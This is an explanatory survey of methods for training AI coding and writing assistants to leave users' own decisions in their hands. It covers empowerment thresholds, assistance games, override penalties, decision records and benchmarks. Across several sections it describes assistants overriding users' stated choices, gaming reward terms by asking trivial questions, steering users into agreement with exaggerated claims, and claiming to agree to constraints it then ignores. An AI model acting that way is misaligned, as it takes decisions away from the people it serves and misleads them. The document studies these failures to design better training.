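With η = 0.32, the value in the simulated experiments, the continuation's total probability must stay above 0.80. The assistant learns to finish the first line and stop before "key", which is only a variable name. With η = 4, the value in the study with people, the total only has to stay above 0.0625. The continuation then includes ".email", which makes the program treat two customers with the same email address as the same customer. That may well be the most important choice in the program, since a couple who share an email address would lose one of their records.

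The threshold treats one large surprise the same as many small ones. A threshold of 4 bits allows about 90 tokens with a probability of 97% each, but it also allows a single token with a probability of 10%.

Empowerment, measured as the mutual information between the user's next token and the later text, can't exceed the entropy of that token. The negative logarithm of the token's probability is a rough estimate of this entropy from one sample. If the next token is nearly certain, writing it therefore gives the user almost no influence by this measure. But a token can be hard to predict and still have little effect on the rest of the program.

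### Results with people and a simulated programmer

The method is meant for human-written code, but Ellis and colleagues trained on programs written by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The programs were attempted solutions to 4,138 competition problems. The researchers kept the ones that failed their tests, so whether a program worked played no part in the training.

In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two short Python problems. They worked alone for 25 minutes and then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One had Empower training, and the other was the same model without it, with suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

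| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more in practice. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and 17 participants said they had to delete less of its work. Only 61% found its suggestions more relevant, a majority small enough that it could be chance. According to the Ellis and colleagues project page, the untrained assistant's suggestions were often based on wrong assumptions about what the user intended.

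This is good evidence that people like a more restrained assistant, at least for short tasks. The deletions are harder to interpret because Empower's suggestions were about half as long as the other assistant's. If accepted suggestions were of typical length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of what they accepted from the other.

The study also can't show whether the threshold itself made the difference, because any training on short continuations might have made the assistant more restrained. The researchers had trained other assistants to reproduce a fixed number of the program's next tokens, but they didn't test these in the main study with people. They also didn't measure ownership, and the problems specified exactly what the program had to do, so participants had few decisions of their own that the assistant could take over.

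The simulated experiments did include these other baselines. Gemma-3-27B played a programmer who could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens. The table gives the share of 554 competition problems where the finished program passed every test.

| Assistant model | Empower | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Untrained, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
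| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

Empower also did better than assistants trained on the next 10 tokens and untrained assistants with a 10-token limit. The paper's October 2025 abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the abstract Ellis and colleagues published for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, leaves that figure out. Based on the figures above, Empower improved on training on the next 20 tokens by 93% to 151%. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, the range was 31% to 191%.

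Even the smaller gains are large, and they suggest that an assistant can help more by stopping sooner. But the simulated programmer was a poor test of whether users still make their own decisions. It was instructed to accept any suggestion that introduced no bugs and either helped solve the problem or improved the code, and it could not change its earlier code. A person might reject a correct line because she wanted to write it differently. The model that simulated the programmer had also written the training programs, so the trained assistants had practiced predicting the same model they later helped. That overlap doesn't explain why Empower did better than the other trained assistants, but real programmers would be harder to predict.

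### Predictable choices that matter

Ideally, according to Ellis and colleagues, the assistant writes predictable boilerplate and the human makes the important design decisions. This division works only if predictable text contains no important decisions.

A standard default can settle a choice the user wants to make herself. Suppose a researcher is writing a program to average survey answers. Most such programs skip missing answers, so a model might give code that skips them a probability of 95%. She thinks people who left a question blank did so for a reason, and she wants to count them separately. The default adds 0.07 bits of surprise, so the assistant would complete it even under the strict threshold of 0.32. Effective empowerment has the same weakness if it is calculated for a typical programmer, because it averages over what people usually do and she is one of the few who would do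 something else.

The user's existing work gives her some protection. The probability estimate depends on the text so far, so if she has already written code that counts blank answers in one question, similar code becomes more likely in the next. Decisions she hasn't written down have no such effect. During training, the model that estimated the probabilities also wasn't given the problem the program was meant to solve.

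Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested whether improbable text is what programmers need to pay attention to. They gave 30 programmers flawed completions from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. In one condition, the editor highlighted the tokens to which Codex had assigned the lowest probabilities. In another, it highlighted the tokens that other programmers had most often changed when correcting the same code. A third condition had no highlights.

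Highlighting the improbable tokens helped no more than highlighting nothing, while highlighting the frequently edited ones helped people finish faster and make more targeted edits. In one example, the improbable token was a correct function name. The mistake was a "1" that should have been "−1", and only the highlights based on edits marked it.

The experiment concerned errors rather than preferences, and newer models may estimate probabilities better. But better estimates would not solve the problem, since a name can be hard to predict just because many names would do. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest learning from large records of programmers' edits. An assistant could use these records to stop where users often change what it writes, which is a better sign of whether they would object. It would still miss choices that only a few users care about.

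Completing the most likely text could also make users' choices more alike. Suppose 95 of 100 programmers would skip missing answers on their own, and the assistant suggests skipping them to everyone. If three of the other five accept the suggestion because it is on the screen, 98 programs will skip missing answers. Future models may then be trained on those programs and become even more likely to suggest skipping. Ellis and colleagues did not measure whether participants' programs became more similar.

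An assistant that stops early should steer users toward common choices less than one that continues past the point where programmers diverge, though probably still more than having no assistant would. The user sees each suggestion before accepting it, and a default she knowingly accepts is not a takeover. One extension that Ellis and colleagues propose would remove this safeguard, because the agent would automatically take actions it infers the person would predictably take.

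### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the person and the assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal, θ, that only the person knows at first, so the assistant has to infer it from the person's actions.

In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues set such a game in a version of Minecraft, where players build houses from blocks. Only the person sees the blueprint, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. Placing or removing a block earns +1 if it brings the house closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes the house further from it, whether the person or the assistant makes the change.

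PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, failed at this game. Early in training, the assistant's placements were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict both the finished house and the person's next action. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible moves before choosing one.

The resulting assistant responds to corrections. In one example it builds the walls too tall, the person removes one block, and the assistant removes the other extra blocks. In a study, 16 participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Laidlaw and colleagues say the approach discourages an assistant from assuming it knows the user's goal.

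They also tested an assistant much like Empower's, which acted only when it was confident of the person's next move. A simulated builder needed 245 actions working alone, 240 with this cautious assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. An assistant that leaves every unpredictable step to the user may therefore provide much less help than it could, although results from a block-building game may not carry over to code or prose.

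The reward in this game accounts for the person's design for the house but not her wish to build it herself. If she wants to lay the roof and the assistant does it first, the score is the same as if she had done it, just as it is when a coding assistant rewrites a function the user had begun. One variant of the reward could be worse because it would give the assistant a direct incentive to take over. To get PPO to act more, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, and they warn that this could lead an assistant to prevent the person from acting so that it can do the work instead.

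An assistant that is unsure what the user wants will leave the choice to the user only if its doubt is large enough. Suppose it has to choose which duplicate record to keep, and its reward is 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, minus 0.1 if it asks first. If it is 70% sure the user wants the newest record, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from going ahead and 0.9 from asking, so it asks. If it is 97% sure, it expects 0.94 from going ahead, so it keeps the newest record without asking and overrides the few users who want the oldest.

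A very confident assistant might not defer to the user even when she objects, because in an assistance game what she says is evidence about her goal, not a rule to follow. Suppose the assistant initially thinks there is a 3% chance that she wants to keep the oldest record rather than the newest. She then says "keep the oldest", which the assistant believes people are 20 times as likely to say when they mean it as when they have misspoken. Its estimate rises to only 38%. It still thinks she probably wants the newest record, so it may ask her again or, if the penalty for asking is high enough, ignore what she said.

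The assistant can also be confident because it never considered the right goal. Du and colleagues simulated a person trapped among heavy blocks and an assistant that inferred where she wanted to go and moved the blocks. She always reached her destination when it was one of the two the assistant considered, but 55% of the time when it wasn't. In the failures, the assistant moved a block onto her destination. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information about her goal. An assistant that maximized her empowerment instead freed her every time, but she took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the first assistant considered the right destination.

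Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying assistance games to language models, with chat messages as the actions. For a general assistant, θ would be a written description of the task, and another model would judge whether the conversation had completed it. If the description said that the user wanted to write the conclusion herself, the judge could take that into account. For a coding assistant, they propose that the goal be a set of tests, some of which are hidden from the user. As in ColBench, the assistant would have a reason to ask about anything the tests might check, but not about whether the user prefers a plain loop.

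## Rewards that count the user's decisions alongside success

Developers could use a reward with two parts, one that scores the artifact and one that scores how the assistant treated the user's decisions, such as her preference for a plain loop. They would have to choose how to combine the two parts and find a reliable way to measure the second.

### Sums, limits and conditions

Let s be the success score of the finished artifact, from 0 to 1. Let k be the share of the user's decisions that the assistant kept or changed with her consent, and let n be the number it overrode. Three ways to combine them are:

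- a weighted sum, R = s + βk, where β sets how much the decisions count
- a limit, under which training maximizes the average of s while keeping the average of n at or below some number c
- a condition, under which R = s if n = 0, and R = 0 otherwise

Suppose a user states five decisions. The assistant's code has a 60% chance of passing the tests if it follows them all and an 80% chance if it overrides one. Under the weighted sum with β = 0.5, the average reward is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 for following all five and 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 for overriding one. Following them all earns more only when β is above 1. With a limit of c = 0.1, the assistant can override a decision for one such user in ten, for an average success rate of 62%. Under the condition, an override earns nothing, so the assistant follows all five.

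The condition protects the user best, but it penalizes the assistant as much for renaming one of her variables as for discarding her whole design. A limit on the average number of overrides doesn't guarantee protection for any particular user, because the assistant will learn to use the permitted overrides wherever they raise success most.

Similar formulas have been used in shared control, where a person and a program steer the same machine. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built a copilot for a moon-landing game and a real drone. The copilot estimates the value of each possible action, discards those below a threshold, and takes the remaining action closest to the pilot's. An assistant with a similar rule would keep the user's loop instead of switching to a library routine if the loop passed the tests 95% of the time and the routine 96%,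 because the loop is nearly as good. Reddy and colleagues kept the copilot close to the pilot's input because people steer by watching what their actions do, so they steer worse when the machine ignores them.

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, put the overrides into the reward itself. One of their copilots loses a fixed amount λ whenever it replaces the pilot's action. The right λ is hard to guess because it depends on the scale of the game's scores, so they also let training find it:

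max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[ s + λ(c − n) ]

Training raises λ when the copilot overrides the pilot more often than the limit allows and lowers it when the copilot overrides less often. In the example with five decisions, λ would settle near 0.2, the amount one override adds to the chance of success. Another of Tan and colleagues' copilots can override the pilot only a fixed number of times per game, after which the pilot's actions always go through. They report higher scores and fewer interventions than with the earlier threshold method, but their pilots were simulated.

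A related approach counts what players want besides winning. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) observes that game agents trained to win may dominate their human teammates. Its agent for the team game *Honor of Kings* learns to help people reach their own goals in a match while still being able to win. In tests with real players, the agent gave them a better experience.

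A copilot can easily count its overrides because it receives every action the pilot takes. Counting overrides in a conversation is harder because someone first has to list the user's decisions.

### A record of the user's decisions

Such a record could start with a copy of the user's files or draft, since her existing work shows some of her decisions. After each of her messages, a language model would add any decision she stated or confirmed, with a quotation as evidence, and update earlier entries if she changed her mind. At the end, a program or another model would compare each entry with the artifact and mark the decision as kept, changed with consent, or overridden.

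For the function that removes duplicate customer records, part of the record might look like this:

| Decision | Evidence | Check in the finished function |
|---|---|---|
| Use a plain loop | Her first message | A program looks for a loop and for calls to the library routine |
| Keep the newest duplicate | Her answer to a question | A test with two versions of one record |
| Call the list "customers" | Code she had already written | A search for the name |
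| Write comments a beginner can follow | Her third message | A language model reads the comments |

The last check is the least reliable, and most checks on prose would be like it. A program can find a loop, but deciding whether an edited paragraph still makes the writer's point takes judgment.

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses checks like these to test agents that work through a computer's command line. Of its 1,658 checklist items, 1,103 draw on evidence from the conversation, 413 on the files and other results, and 142 on both. Each item specifies what counts as a failure. The judge, a language model, can pass an agent only by citing a quotation or another concrete record, and it must go by the files if the agent's account conflicts with them.

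When agents failed to follow a constraint from earlier in the conversation, the finished work contradicted it in 91.3% of cases. In failures where the checklist also covered what the agent had said about the constraint, the agent passed all of those items 53.3% of the time. A judge that read only the conversation would often have rewarded an agent for agreeing to something it then didn't do.

Mistakes in the record would also affect training. When Tang and colleagues used a model to collect episodes, a second check removed nearly half of them. If the record includes decisions the user never made, the assistant loses reward for ignoring them and may learn to treat every passing remark as an order.

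The success score must also use the record of the user's decisions, because a fixed test can contradict them. If the reward requires both passing the test and following her decisions, the assistant would then receive no reward whether it followed her or not. Developers would have to drop the test or rewrite it to match what she decided.

### The six choices again

The earlier function had six open choices, three of which affected the tests. With a reward for success and a penalty of 0.1 per question, the assistant did best by asking about two of them. Suppose developers add to the reward β times the share of the six choices that the user made or confirmed. Each question then adds an extra β/6.

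The assistant guesses one of the three graded choices correctly 95% of the time. Asking about it adds 0.05 to the chance of success but reduces the reward by 0.1, so asking raises the total reward only when β/6 exceeds 0.05, which means β above 0.3. Asking about an ungraded choice adds nothing to the chance of success, so β/6 must exceed 0.1, which means β above 0.6. This threshold is the same for all three ungraded choices, so above it the assistant asks about everything.

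| β | Asks about two | Asks about all three graded choices | Asks about all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.30 |

At β = 0.9, the user has to answer a question about the wording of the comments whether or not she cares about it, because the bonus is the same for choices she wants to make and choices she would gladly leave to the assistant.

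A penalty for overriding stated decisions avoids this. In the earlier example, the user said she wanted a plain loop, and the assistant expected a reward of 0.75 if it complied and 0.76 if it used the library instead. Any penalty above 0.01 makes complying the better choice, so the user gets the loop she asked for. The penalty gives the assistant no reason to ask more questions, so it still asks two.

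A penalty on overrides does nothing, however, for choices the user hasn't mentioned, and it can give a slight advantage to an assistant that finishes before she has had a chance to decide anything. If she has not yet asked for a loop, the assistant earns 0.76 by using the library at once. If it pauses and she speaks up, it earns at most 0.75.

The record would also have to cover work she wants to do herself. The assistant lost 0.1 in reward by waiting for her to write the line that compares two names, so the penalty for writing it first would have to be more than 0.1, which is ten times the penalty that protects the loop.

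### Benchmarks as a source for the second score

Benchmarks already measure some of what such a reward would need. Liu and colleagues give each agent the same 101 tasks twice, once with complete instructions and once with a simulated user who supplies details gradually, changes requirements and intervenes six times according to a script. One scenario includes a tempting improvement outside the task and tests whether the agent makes it without permission. Another checks for files that nobody requested.

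Of the interactive runs that completed the task, 91.0% failed at least one collaboration check. The checks also cover things like noticing an error buried in a long output, so this figure isn't a takeover rate. The results on particular scenarios are more informative. Agents succeeded much more often at following a series of changing requests (98.8%) than at keeping to constraints the user had set earlier in the conversation (54.4%) or handling conflicting instructions (29.3%).

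The benchmark's headline score multiplies the rate of task success by a score for collaboration. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's Codex, completed 49.5% of the interactive tasks but scored only 17.1% for collaboration, which gives a headline score of 8.5%. Multiplying keeps a high score on one measure from making up for a low score on the other, much as the condition does. The formula would need changes to work as a training reward. It multiplies two averages, so it doesn't show whether the agent did both things well in the same conversation. An agent also gets credit for a type of scenario only if it passes in at least 75% of the tasks where the scenario comes up, so an improvement from 40% to 70% wouldn't raise the score.

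Users don't have all their preferences ready at the start, and *ACCORD* (2026) tests how agents handle this in online shopping and travel booking. Its simulated users have some preferences they forgot to mention, some they will relax, some that no available option can satisfy, and some they form only when they see an option. For example, someone buying running shoes may not know that some have carbon-fiber plates until the agent mentions a pair.

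In shopping, the agents did worst on preferences of this last type, with average scores from 0.09 to 0.30 out of 1, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 for preferences the user hadn't mentioned. A direct question can't uncover a preference that doesn't exist yet. An override penalty wouldn't help either, because the user hasn't decided anything until the agent shows her the choice.

*ACCORD* also scores the same results in two ways that correspond roughly to the weighted sum and the condition. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models tested, satisfied 81% of travel preferences on average. Each scenario had about 11 preferences, and the model satisfied all of them in only 21% of scenarios. A reward that required all of them would have been zero in roughly four out of five attempts, and reinforcement learning works poorly when nearly every attempt gets the same score.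 The condition is therefore more practical for a short list of firm decisions than for everything a user might like.

The simplest source for the second score would be a language model that reads the whole collaboration and rates it. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 115 hours of screen recordings of 50 professionals working with AI agents on problems from their own jobs. Annotators labeled what the professionals did with 692 pieces of the agents' work. The professionals adopted 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%.

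The models predicted people's satisfaction poorly. The correlation between their predictions and the professionals' own ratings was 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. Gemini predicted an average of 4.83 for steps that people rated 1 out of 5, and 4.95 for steps they rated 5. An assistant trained on Gemini's ratings would get almost the same reward whether or not the user was satisfied.

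Models were better at recognizing whether a user had adopted, modified or rejected a piece of work when they had a recording of what she did. On a score from 0 to 1 that weights the three outcomes equally, GPT-6 Astra reached 0.71 on a subset of the cases and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.68. Guessing "adopt" every time would score 0.27. Hayati and colleagues suggest that such labels could provide feedback for training without anyone having to ask the user. The labeling requires a recording because people often act outside the chat. An architect in the study liked the zoning in an agent's floor plan but rebuilt the walls herself in her design program, which the agent could not see.

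These labels are still only a substitute for a record of decisions. A professional may reject a video clip because the sound is bad, or adopt a plan without noticing that it reverses something she wanted.

Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Position*, who argue that research on coding agents has neglected the people who use them, propose two measures of how well users can steer an agent. For what they call response steerability, a user intervenes partway through a task, and the measure compares what the agent does next with what she intended:

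S = E[ sim(τ′, τ*) ]

Here τ′ is the agent's sequence of actions after the intervention, τ* is a reference sequence that carries out the user's change, and "sim" measures how similar the two are. The other measure, structural steerability, compares the points where the agent offers the user a choice with the points where an expert would have offered one.

Structural steerability would address the main gap in the override penalty, because an agent that never paused for a decision would score badly even before the user said anything. But its reference comes from experts, who might pause over the database design and not the comments, while a teacher preparing sample code for her class could want the reverse. Wang and colleagues propose both measures as goals for future research and haven't tested them as rewards.

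### Training on separate edits

Writers would keep more control if an assistant offered separate edits that each made sense alone. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to do this for arguments from online debates that were abusive, unclear or not serious. Their reward is a weighted sum:

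R = α · r_arg + (1 − α) · r_edit

r_edit is the share of edits that pass three automatic checks. An edit must keep the sentence's meaning close to the original, must not damage the sentence's grammar when applied alone, and must resemble the edits people make. r_arg is another model's score for how appropriate the argument becomes after applying only the edits that passed, so an edit that fails a check can't earn credit by improving the final text.

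The researchers also trained a version on appropriateness alone, so this is one of the few writing experiments that vary only the reward. The maximum score for similarity to the original argument is 1.

| Training | Edits passing all checks | Similarity to original | Arguments made appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 0.71 | 40.4% |
| Appropriateness only | 31.6% | 0.33 | 89.8% |
| Appropriateness and edits | 66.9% | 0.74 | 42.2% |

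Rewarding only the quality of the finished text more than doubled success and moved the text much further from the writer's original. Training on correctness alone also led to larger rewrites in the code repairs, but models trained to make small edits to code passed the tests just as often. For the arguments, the large changes did raise the score, since it is hard to make an abusive argument appropriate without changing a lot of it.

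The gap in success depends on which edits the writer accepts. If she accepts only those that pass the three checks, the model trained on appropriateness alone fixes 32.4% of the arguments and the model trained on both fixes 36.4%.

Applying the trained model eleven times in a row, each time to its own output, raised its success by another 24 points. Each edit stayed close to the text it changed, but together the edits shifted the argument's meaning. Three raters compared versions of 100 arguments, none of them their own, for overall quality and ranked the eleven-round version first 82% of the time. A writer who accepts one reasonable edit after another could end up with a position she never decided to take, and neither her acceptance of each edit nor the raters' approval would show that this had happened.

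The meaning check is also lenient. Its threshold comes from the most extreme 1% of edits in a collection of human revisions, so deleting a student's "perhaps" would probably pass. The study didn't test whether writers make better use of separate edits or feel more ownership of the result.

### Training to weigh a partner's suggestions

In preliminary experiments reported in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) found that rewarding agents for consensus was counterproductive and often made their answers less correct. A reward for agreement may therefore be a poor way to protect the user's decisions.

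In one of their tasks, for example, a group has to decide which of four cards, showing U, S, 8 and 9, to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is U and 9. A partner suggests turning over 8, which can't disprove the rule whatever is on its back. An agent that seeks consensus accepts the suggestion, and the group agrees on a wrong answer.

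Their training method instead rewards success and penalizes replies that depend on the mere fact that a partner suggested something:

J = E[task reward] − λ₁ · D(π, π_ref) − λ₂ · D(π, π_cf)

Here π is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible replies, and D measures how much two such sets differ. The set π_ref comes from a model that imitates good collaboration. The set π_cf comes from the model itself when it is told that the partner's suggestion will definitely not improve its performance. The last term lowers the reward for a reply that is probable only when the model expects the suggestion to help.

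With GPT-4o as its conversation partner, the trained model scored 0.88 on the card task, compared with 0.81 for ordinary reinforcement learning. It also reached more correct shared conclusions in a task about weighing blocks, even though its training did not reward agreement. The penalty had to be moderate, because at the highest setting tested the model prioritized consistency over solving the task.

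This is good training for problems with a right answer, but it could be bad training for an assistant. Empowerment rewards a person's influence, and this method penalizes one form of it. The merit of a user's preference for a plain loop doesn't depend on whether it helps the code pass the tests, so an assistant should follow it because she asked. A developer who combined the two approaches would have to separate the user's factual claims, which an assistant should examine, from her choices, which it should respect.

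### How these rewards can fail

Any credit for consulting the user encourages the assistant to ask questions just to earn it. The bonus in the six-choice example does this directly, and the share k can do it less visibly. If the user's only stated decision is the loop and the assistant overrides it, k is 0. If the assistant first asks her four trivial questions and follows the answers, k rises to 0.8, even though it still overrides the loop. Counting overrides instead of shares prevents this inflation. Developers could also give credit for a question only if the answer changes what the assistant would have written, which they can check by having it write a draft before it asks.

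Asking too many questions can prevent the assistant from finishing the task. In *ACCORD*, an instruction to consider uncertainty before every step cut Llama-3.1-70B's completion rate on the travel tasks from 95.7% to 22.5%, because it used up its turns on questions. Stronger models were mostly unaffected, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had not been rewarded for asking questions during training.

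An assistant that loses reward for overriding people may also learn to keep quiet about their mistakes. Suppose the user decides to treat customers with the same email address as one person, which would lose a record whenever a couple shares an address. The assistant should warn her, then follow her decision if she keeps it. An override penalty doesn't punish the warning, because objecting to a choice doesn't change it, but it doesn't reward the warning either. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes scenarios in which a user insists on something risky and the agent passes only if it explains the risk. The reward could include a similar check. It should apply only to problems the user seems not to know about, or the assistant will learn to object to trivial choices such as variable names.

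It is harder to prevent the assistant from steering the user into agreeing. Suppose the assistant gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests, but only if it respects the user's decisions. Her method passes half the time, and the assistant's passes 90% of the time. Following her method gives an expected reward of 0.5, and overriding her gives 0. If asking to switch reduces the reward by 0.1 and she agrees with probability q, asking gives an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.4q − 0.1, which is 0.6 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. Training would therefore favor whatever wording gets people to agree, and the formula doesn't distinguish an honest explanation from an exaggerated one.

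Developers can reduce the reward for steering users by counting consent only if the assistant presented the user's own option fairly, and by checking the assistant's factual claims against the files. With simulated users, they can also write down the user's preference before the conversation starts. In *ACCORD*, if a user settles for less on a flexible preference that the agent could have satisfied, the agent gets only part of the credit, even if the user agreed willingly. These methods work less well with real people, because nobody has written down their original preferences and they sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

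Simulated users can also give meaningless approval. Liu and colleagues forbid theirs to endorse any technical choice the script doesn't mention, since the agent would treat the endorsement as the user's sign-off. With that and other rules, 98% of the audited runs had no harmful departure from the script. Scripts can thus give an assistant firm decisions to respect during training. But a script's author decides which choices matter, and an assistant could learn to respect only the kinds of decisions that appear in scripts and override the rest. *ACCORD* acknowledges that real users are noisier than its simulated ones and may not be more satisfied when scores improve. Records of what people kept and changed in their own work would be a useful correction, even if models can label only part of them reliably.

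Respecting users' decisions can lower success, and some users will accept that, like the one who wants a plain loop. The size of the drop varies a great deal between tasks. Success barely fell for Sun and colleagues' software agents, but it fell by more than half in a single round for the argument editor.

Developers who can't accept a large drop in success could instead set a minimum success level and train the assistant to override as few of the user's decisions as possible while meeting it. If the user's decisions would push success below that minimum, the assistant should tell her how they are likely to hurt the result and let her choose. For this to happen, the reward must not count it as the assistant's failure when she keeps her decisions.
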